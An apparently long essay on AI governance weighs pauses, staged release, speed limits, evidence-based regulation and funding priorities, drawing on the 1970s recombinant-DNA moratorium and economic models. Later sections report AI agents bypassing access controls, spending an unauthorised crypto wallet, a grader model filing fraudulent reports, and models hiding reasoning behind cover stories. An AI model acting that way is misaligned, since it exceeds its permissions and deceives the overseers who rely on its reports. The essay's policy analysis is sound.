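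A delay can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to expose the danger, provided the possible loss is very large. Suppose a technology would be useful for fifty periods but has a 1% chance of causing harm 1,000 times as large as one period's benefit. Delaying it by one period is worthwhile if, were the technology harmful, the delay would have more than about a 10% chance of revealing that.

### When the rule is the step nobody can undo

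The case for waiting to regulate uses the same mathematics. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, for instance when a firm has to buy equipment it can't use for anything else. A ban can also break up a research team that won't come back together after the ban ends.

In this version of the example, people can withdraw the technology. If it is harmful, it now does 100 of damage in each period of use, and the damage stops when people stop using it. People learn whether it is harmful after one period of use. The government is considering a ban that it could never repeal.

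| Policy | Expected value at a 10% chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Never ban it | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2 |
| Ban it now, for good | 0 |
| Allow it for one period, then ban it if it is harmful | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 |

A government that considered only the first two rows would mistakenly impose the ban. Waiting to regulate is worth 8 because it keeps open the choice of allowing the technology.

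But the government may also be able to impose a pause that it can lift later. If researchers could discover during the pause whether the technology was harmful, the pause would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than any policy in the table. If they could discover this only by using the technology, they would learn nothing from the pause, and allowing the technology would be better. So option value is a good argument against permanent rules made in ignorance, but a much weaker one against temporary rules that let researchers learn more first.

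Temporary rules tend to last, though, because an official who lifts one will be blamed if something goes wrong, while hardly anyone notices the benefits lost by keeping it. Giving the rule an expiry date helps. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, starts from the same evidence dilemma as the International AI Safety Report and concludes that governments should build their capacity to govern AI now. That is a sensible first step for undecided governments, because expertise is useful whether they later restrict AI or leave it alone.

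### The moratorium that biologists lifted

Biologists paused part of their own field in the 1970s and later relaxed the rules. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by a then-new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, although nobody had shown that the resulting bacteria would be dangerous. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria that might spread among people.

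In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work should resume with precautions matched to the suspected danger, but that scientists should still not attempt the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules in 1976, which set four levels of containment and provided for the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as experience accumulated and tests failed to find the feared dangers. In one set of tests, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria hardly ever infected mice.

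The precaution did little harm because it was reversible. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, and American regulators approved the first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, in 1982. Some of the scientists thought even this was too much. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm was a mistake.

Biologists learned little about the danger from the pause itself. It gave them time to agree on precautions, and most of the evidence came later, from work done under them. They also had advantages that AI regulators lack. The field was small, the NIH paid for much of the research and could withhold its money, and no company had yet built a business on the technique. Governments also don't always relax their rules when fears fade. European governments have found it much harder to loosen theirs on genetically modified crops.

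### How quickly should AI spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea of option value to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would damage every industry that has switched, and some of them couldn't switch back. The damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't be one.

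Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do least harm. In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance that a disaster is coming at 20%. They doubled a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk, taken from a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuses. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive and does damage worth one to five times an industry's output. They also assume that half the industries that have switched to the new technology are then unable to switch back.

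If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, it is best to phase it in across all industries over about 40 years. The paper's formula implies that only about 3% of industries should have switched to it after 20 years, and about 29% after 30. By then, the chance of a disaster still to come has fallen from 20% to about 5%.

If the technology adds 1.8 points instead, full adoption should take *longer*, almost 60 years, for two reasons. A technology that improves faster would do more damage if it turned out to be harmful. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so losing the first few years matters less. The result holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces. In industries where the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

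Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Industries might also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest taxes that differ by industry or, where that isn't practical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

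The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They argue that people can often recognise a possible misuse before a technology is widespread. That may be true of cyberattacks, but twenty years without a disaster are much less reassuring if hardly anyone has used the technology.

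### Learning by releasing

In 2025 Sam Altman said in an interview that the only way to deal with AI's risks was to "ship product and learn". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) examines when this is right. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm depends on how widely people use the technology, so they learn nothing if nobody uses it. Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory, which is roughly what Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

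The results also depend on whether society can withdraw the technology and whether the planner would have adopted it without learning more. Gans calls the planner "optimistic" if they would have adopted it and "pessimistic" if not.

| | If society can withdraw the technology | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only by using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may have reason to try it |
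| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should change nothing |

The example of the ban shows why a pessimist might try a technology. With a 10% chance of harm, the first period of use has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so a pessimist who considered only that period would refuse. But the first period also shows whether the technology is harmful, which raises the expected value of the next period to 9 and the total to 8.

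Gans makes a good point that laboratories can't reproduce some of AI's effects. Laboratory tests can't show what chatbots will do to schools, for example, because students and teachers will change their habits in response. But Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, which people can notice and then try to repair, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn from the harm and repair it.

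Releasing a system to a few people may be enough. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator either allow a release or first require a trial with a limited number of users. The regulator would then use the trial's results to approve a wider release or withdraw the system. In the paper's model, the first few users provide the most information. For example, if a trial with 10,000 people were certain to reveal the harm, a trial with 100 might have a 10% chance of revealing it, and a trial with 2,500 a 50% chance.

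Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why a tax on harm would not be enough. Developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society, and a developer who thinks a system is harmless expects to pay nothing. The regulator can't adjust the tax for each developer's optimism, because developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to get a lower rate. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. A limit on the number of users works regardless of what the developer believes.

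Their example of a limited release is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model while the company learned about the risks. Their argument assumes that a regulator can reverse the release. If it can't, they conclude that the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. A trial has no value then because there is no later decision for it to inform.

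Even tests within a company can affect people who never agreed to take part, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did. A capable enough system might do irreversible damage before anyone decides to release it, so the line between learning in the laboratory and learning by release is less clear than in Gans's table.

### A limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about AI both by using it and by taking time to study it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both in a model where a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Going faster reveals some dangers sooner but risks locking them in, while going slower delays the benefits. The model also includes a regulator, who doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's.

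Koh and Sanguanmoo propose capping how much the company can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information, and the company is free to go slower. The cap rises if the evidence is reassuring and stops rising if it is not.

The proof that no other rule offers a better guarantee in the worst case assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. If such a company holds back, it probably knows something worrying, and society is better off letting it wait. If it wants to go faster, the regulator can't tell whether it has good news or is ignoring other people's losses, so the cap applies.

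They also prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace halfway through. That matters because a company that expects a rule to change may behave differently to influence the change. The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA worked a little like a speed limit, since they allowed more as biologists learned more.

A regulator would find it harder to use such a limit for AI. It would need a measure of scale, and the obvious candidates, such as computing power or the number of users, don't track danger very closely. It would also have to know its own best pace, which depends on the disputed probabilities it was hoping to learn about. The theorem gives a good reason to prefer an adjustable cap to a fixed one, but it doesn't show where to set the cap.

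### What to do with the extra time

A pause can be useful even if researchers learn nothing about the size of the danger, provided they use the time to reduce it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and doing safety research. In this model, nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides.

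The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that going at full speed from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. It also thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk below about 5% and to delay no stage of development by more than a year.

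The regulator may be unable to keep both promises. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the reduction takes more than 30 months, and the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

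Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research and then repeating the original course of development. Because the company's computing power doubles every six months, repeating the same work a year later takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the rest can continue safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the main scenario at full speed. Customers get no service for the first two and a half years, and so lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

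When to pause depends on a comparison much like the one in the two-period example. An extra month of safety research makes all later development a little safer, but people spend that month living with existing systems. Early on, those systems are not very dangerous and most of the risk lies ahead. A one-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate, lowers the risk from 75% to about 72%. By month 16, the same pause would do more harm than good.

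There may be a case for waiting before pausing. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies at the end. A one-year pause then works best if it begins in the ninth or tenth month, when it lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The gain is small, and it depends on recognising the right moment to pause.

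If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because people live with dangerous systems for longer. In that case, one rule Gan examines, which moves most computing power away from building stronger AI, would raise the risk by about five percentage points. Gan says the numbers are judgments, not estimates, and they shouldn't be used to choose the length of a real pause. They do show why advocates of a pause need evidence that safety research works, in addition to evidence of danger.

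### Rivals and people who cannot wait

Most of these models have either a single decision-maker or a regulator that can control every company that matters. Guerreiro and colleagues consider one country, and Gan represents the rival only through the one-year deadline. In reality, a competitor may release a similar system while a company waits.

We can add a rival to the two-period example. Suppose there is a chance r that the rival releases the technology while we wait, that everyone suffers if it is harmful, and that the rival keeps the extra benefits if it is not. Waiting now prevents the loss only if the rival holds back too, so the condition for waiting becomes

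p × q × (1 − r) × L > (1 − p) × b.

If the chance of harm is 10% and the delay is certain to expose it, waiting is better only if the chance of a release by the rival is below 10%. If the chance of harm is 50%, waiting is better unless the chance of a release is above 90%. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a weaker argument when the danger is more likely. An agreement that makes rivals less likely to go ahead also increases the value of every test during the delay.

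The models also give too little weight to lost benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman model the economy as a single household that lives forever, so it can enjoy next century whatever it misses in this one. But a patient who dies while a treatment is delayed never benefits from it, and most adults alive today would be old or dead before a 60-year rollout was complete. A fair calculation would count the treatments they missed as a permanent loss.

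These models don't fit extinction well either. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy continues after the disaster with less output, and they acknowledge that the trade-off may be different when lives are at stake. If L is the loss from extinction, almost any delay in which we learn something passes the test. Critics of a pause can still argue that the danger is too unlikely, that we would learn nothing from the delay, or that rivals would not stop.

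## Will the evidence come in time?

Waiting helps only if people learn something while they can still use it. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, this is difficult with AI because the systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma" in which they risk acting too early or too late.

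AI systems have improved quickly over the past year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions among the recent advances. By November, Mills reported, a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of its Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Meanwhile, safety testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

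### Smoke but no alarm

Some people propose to start worrying when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever humans can, is clearly close. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the signal they are waiting for will never come.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke began to fill the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in a group hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. People get up and leave when it sounds, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under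 a door.

Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is coming but none that everyone accepts as a warning, because people can always explain a sign away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the win partly showed that chess needs less general intelligence than people had thought. People can raise the same doubt about every later success.

We also can't rely on experts to see the event coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. A forecaster can reason correctly and still get no warning. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is 20 at the start and still 20 just before the 1 appears.

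These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yudkowsky picked two famous mistakes. He admits that people also said "decades away" when flight really was decades away. So the argument shows that an expert's doubts are weak evidence that AGI is far off, but it doesn't show that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky predicted that until AGI arrived, people would never be able to call it imminent without fear of embarrassment. That part of his prediction now looks wrong. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies say publicly that AGI is imminent, and world leaders discuss it at the United Nations. But he was right that no single event would settle the argument. Pinker was still arguing against AI doom in late November, four months after the companies disclosed the break-ins.

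### Would people stop in time?

Critics of AI alarm often argue that humanity will have many chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs this argument from newspaper articles and interviews, roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
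3. People can intervene at each checkpoint.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe.

Pinker said in 2019 that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

One mistake could defeat all five checkpoints. If they were independent and each had a 70% chance of stopping the danger, all five would fail only about once in 400 times. But if there is a 5% chance that nobody recognises the system as dangerous, the chance of failure is at least 5%, however many checkpoints there are.

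Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in the four checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. This reply assumes the system would also be superhuman at persuasion and planning. A critic who expects real systems to be very good at some things and poor at others can still hope that the later checkpoints would work.

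The first checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then persuade everyone else not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would manage either. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

Companies did a little better in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold until it had new safeguards. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. So people do sometimes stop at a checkpoint, but these stops were brief and voluntary, and the companies could resume whenever they chose. OpenAI has since released Astra. The argument establishes that people could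 prevent a catastrophe, which is a much weaker claim than that they will.

### Who gains when governments ask for more evidence?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's 2024 bill on large AI models partly because he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

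People who take this view usually ask about marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. If a terrorist can find the same instructions in a library, restricting a chatbot achieves little. They still want governments to act in the meantime, and they support testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers, who may break a company's terms of service by probing its model for dangerous behaviour.

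Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publicly explaining the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can count openly hostile statements about a group of people more easily than they can detect that a model associates the group with worse jobs. And much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

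They also argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which opposed action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed the California bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They add that the *Path* article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

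The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but we can't judge from it whether a particular demand for evidence is reasonable, because people make the same demand in the same words whether the danger is real or imaginary. There was a great deal of evidence against tobacco by 1965, whereas nobody is withholding proof that superintelligence would kill everyone. The comparison with tobacco works better for what AI companies already know about their own models.

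### Rules that produce evidence

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues divide regulation into substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, for example, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because governments learn more through such rules.

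They list fifteen measures of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They hope, among other things, to change what companies write down. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent may later use the document in court. If the law requires such records and lets courts compare them with those of rival developers, a company that has looked carefully for dangers is better off than one that has avoided looking.

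Developers complain that the paperwork would be a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. If the information later persuades lawmakers to go further, it will have served its purpose. This is convincing for large companies but less so for a small developer that crosses a threshold by accident, although registering a model is not a great hardship.

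In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the United States did not require incident reports or whistleblower protections for AI. Three states have since passed laws that fill part of the gap, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
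| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

All three are mainly process rules. They leave developers free to build what they like, so they keep options open, which a permanent ban would not. The audits matter most for the quality of the evidence, because a company that reports on itself chooses what to look for.

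The laws may still miss the evidence that matters. In September 2026 Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the recent misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents. If he is right, lawmakers wrote their definitions for bigger disasters. But a small failure that reveals how a system behaves can be more useful to regulators than a larger accident with an ordinary cause.

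### Deciding in advance what would count

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If AI has no natural alarm, perhaps people can choose a signal beforehand and rehearse the response. An if-then commitment does roughly this. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, nobody outside the company will get access to it until certain safeguards are in place.

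People who disagree about the danger can sign the same commitment. A sceptic who thinks the test result will never occur expects to give up nothing, and a worried person gets a response agreed before any emergency. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, which is a stricter trigger than proof of danger.

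Such a commitment works only if its test detects the danger, and models that behave differently under testing could keep the "if" condition from ever being met. The company may also change its promise, since most of these frameworks are voluntary and a developer that falls behind its rivals can rewrite the threshold just before crossing it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind decides which dangers to prepare for. For most risks it recommends "observe and mitigate", which means releasing the technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. It cites airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. "Observe and mitigate" fails for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because nobody can safely wait for one to happen before acting.

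They therefore divide severe risks by whether anyone can foresee how the necessary abilities would arise. They work now on deliberate misuse and on systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. They defer work on the new dangers that superintelligence might bring and on "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it learns new concepts while in use.

Deferral is safe only if the warning comes early enough. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities will not jump suddenly as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, but they do not assume that this will take a long time. Suppose the first clear signs of a danger appear when developers have a tenth of the resources needed to produce it. If those resources take two years to grow tenfold, people have two years to respond, but if AI systems take over the research, the same growth could take only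 three months. Shah and colleagues hope that AI will speed up safety research as well, but concede that it may speed up research on new abilities more.

One of Shah and colleagues' reasons for deferring goal drift already needs another look. They thought AI systems were far behind humans at picking up new concepts during use, and cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched a new version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz. Solving puzzles does not show that a system's goals will drift, but this ability has improved greatly in eight months, and Shah and colleagues asked developers to watch it so that they would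 notice when the risk became more plausible.

### OpenAI's nineteen incidents

After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI began to publish cases in which its agents had acted without authorisation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted nineteen by 16 October. In one, a government website blocked the first request from an agent doing a research task, and the agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. In its written reasoning, the agent raised the question of permission, then described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

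These cases are direct evidence that capable agents sometimes override a limit to finish a job, even when their own reasoning includes the objection. Bengio has suggested that the Hugging Face break-in resulted from training in which an automated grader failed to spot cheats and rewarded them, making similar cheats more likely. In the hospital case, the grader did not consistently flag what the agent had done. In October, one of OpenAI's grading models itself tried to upload fraudulent reports.

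None of this amounts to loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. The agents were pursuing tasks that people had set, and nothing Forlini describes suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power or that OpenAI could not have stopped them. We also can't tell from these incidents how common such behaviour is. Nineteen cases in ten thousand long tasks would be alarming, while nineteen in a billion would suggest that the agents nearly always stay within their limits. OpenAI has extended its monitoring since then, so the number of cases it publishes may rise even if its agents improve.

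The delay before these incidents came to light is more worrying than the damage they did. Most of them happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. Schmidt asked whether humans would fail to notice, and in these cases they often didn't notice for a whole summer, even though the agents were running on the company's own systems.

Outsiders sometimes noticed incidents first. After they revealed that OpenAI's agents had run their own message board on a German wiki, the company said that neither it nor other AI researchers had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. On 16 September, OpenAI announced its voluntary reporting rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a wider catalogue, had collected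 44 cases from various sources, 25 of which involved both an agent exceeding its task and some form of deception. Any such catalogue includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

A sceptic can reasonably see all this as ordinary engineering. The failures did limited harm, the likely cause is a known flaw in training, and OpenAI responded by cutting off models' access to the live internet during training and tests. A worried reader will answer that the same flaw would be far more dangerous in a more capable system, and that the company found it late. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether developers will fix such flaws as fast as models become more capable, and nineteen cases from one company cannot settle that.

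### What the laboratory staff fear

Mills's sources told her that the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the public has not seen, had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

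These people have better access than any outside forecaster, and many of them would presumably gain from a successful release. But they are anonymous, readers cannot examine the tests, and people who contact a journalist are probably more worried than their colleagues. Their statements show that the concern inside the companies is serious, but not whether a model would try to escape or how it would behave if it did.

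Developers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, as in the case of the cryptocurrency wallet. Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". OpenAI has confirmed part of this. Fortune reports that its own evaluations of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. If this continues, records of later incidents will be poorer than those OpenAI has published, and a year with few reported incidents could mean either that models have become safer or that people can no longer see what they do.

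Sceptics can point out that the companies are holding the models back, as the checkpoint argument predicts, and this is somewhat reassuring. But unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic itself told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the danger begins during training, a decision not to sell the model comes too late to prevent it.

### Forecasters move their dates

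In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened the group's timelines. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

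The revisions are evidence about speed and don't directly address whether people would lose control, so someone could accept every date and still expect the systems to be obedient. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and that speedup may not continue or occur elsewhere. Worried readers will note that forecasters have underestimated AI before, as the 2022 tournament showed. Sceptics can cite the researcher Ege Erdil, who in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gave only about a 20% chance that a runaway acceleration would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

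The dates matter because laws take time to have an effect. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will probably be able to replace the best researchers before an auditor has examined any company under that law, whereas Erdil's median would give auditors about twelve years of practice before full automation. Lawmakers can bring the first audits forward without deciding between these forecasts, because auditing a few years early wastes some money, while auditing too late may be useless.

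## How high should AI risk stand among other priorities?

Even if the evidence justifies acting on AI risk now, other problems may deserve more attention. A government that funds AI safety research has less money left for vaccines, and a biologist who moves into AI safety stops working on malaria.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare problems on three scales. The importance of a problem is how much good people would do by solving a given share of it. Its tractability is how large a share they would solve by increasing the money or work devoted to it by a given percentage. Its neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar or worker would be, which is greater when few people work on the problem. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

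(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar).

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people in the next ten years, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the world will otherwise spend $10 billion on AI safety over the decade, and that increasing this spending by 1% would remove 0.05% of the risk, saving 40,000 lives in expectation. An extra $1 million is a 0.01% increase, so it would save 400 lives in expectation, at $2,500 each. That is somewhat better than bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. If the world were already going to spend $100 billion, saving a life would cost $25,000, and bednets would be much better.

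The 0.05% is made up, and nobody has a good way to measure the true figure. Greaves and MacAskill's guess, for instance, implies $12,500 a life. The three scales therefore help people see what they disagree about, but they can't rank priorities reliably because their inputs are unreliable.

### Is AI safety still neglected?

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Funding has grown too, although reliable totals are hard to find. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, the grant-maker Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than double the year before. For 2026, Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million, though some of it may go to other causes, and another fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million.

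This growth weakens the case for joining the field. If every doubling of the workforce solves the same share of the problem, one more worker in 2025 did only 400/1,100, or about 36%, as much good as one more worker in 2022. But the other two scales can also change. If the risk over the next decade has tripled since 2022, an extra worker now does slightly more good than one did in 2022. The work may also have become more tractable, now that researchers have misbehaving systems to study.

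Some kinds of AI risk work are more neglected than others. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for research that makes their products follow instructions, but much less reason to pay for outside auditors or studies of how to enforce a pause. A donor should therefore ask whether a particular kind of work is neglected, because the total for the whole field doesn't show this. Neglect isn't always a good sign, though. Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 would have had almost no one else working on his problem, but that wouldn't have made his efforts useful.

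### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments can justify spending on AI risk without counting distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the method that American agencies apply to road safety. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost at most $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

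Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that would save an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. Even if the government ignored everyone not yet born, the benefit would be about $517 billion, still more than the package costs.

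These inputs are deliberately cautious. The benefit grows if we replace them with figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable.

| Input | Cautious figure | More reasonable figure | Effect on the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 5 times as large |
| Value of preventing one death | $7 million | $11.8 million | 1.7 times as large |
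| Yearly discount | 7% | 3% | 1.5 times as large |

With all three changes, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The assumed fall in risk affects this result most and has the weakest support. Shulman and Thornley defend their cautious figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This modest-sounding claim leaves little room for error, because the package needs to lower the risk by about 0.06 points to break even. If it lowered the risk by 0.01 points, the government would get about $65 billion of benefits for its $400 billion.

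AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. On the cautious figures, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill guess that the reduction would be larger, equivalent to one in 10,000 for that sum.

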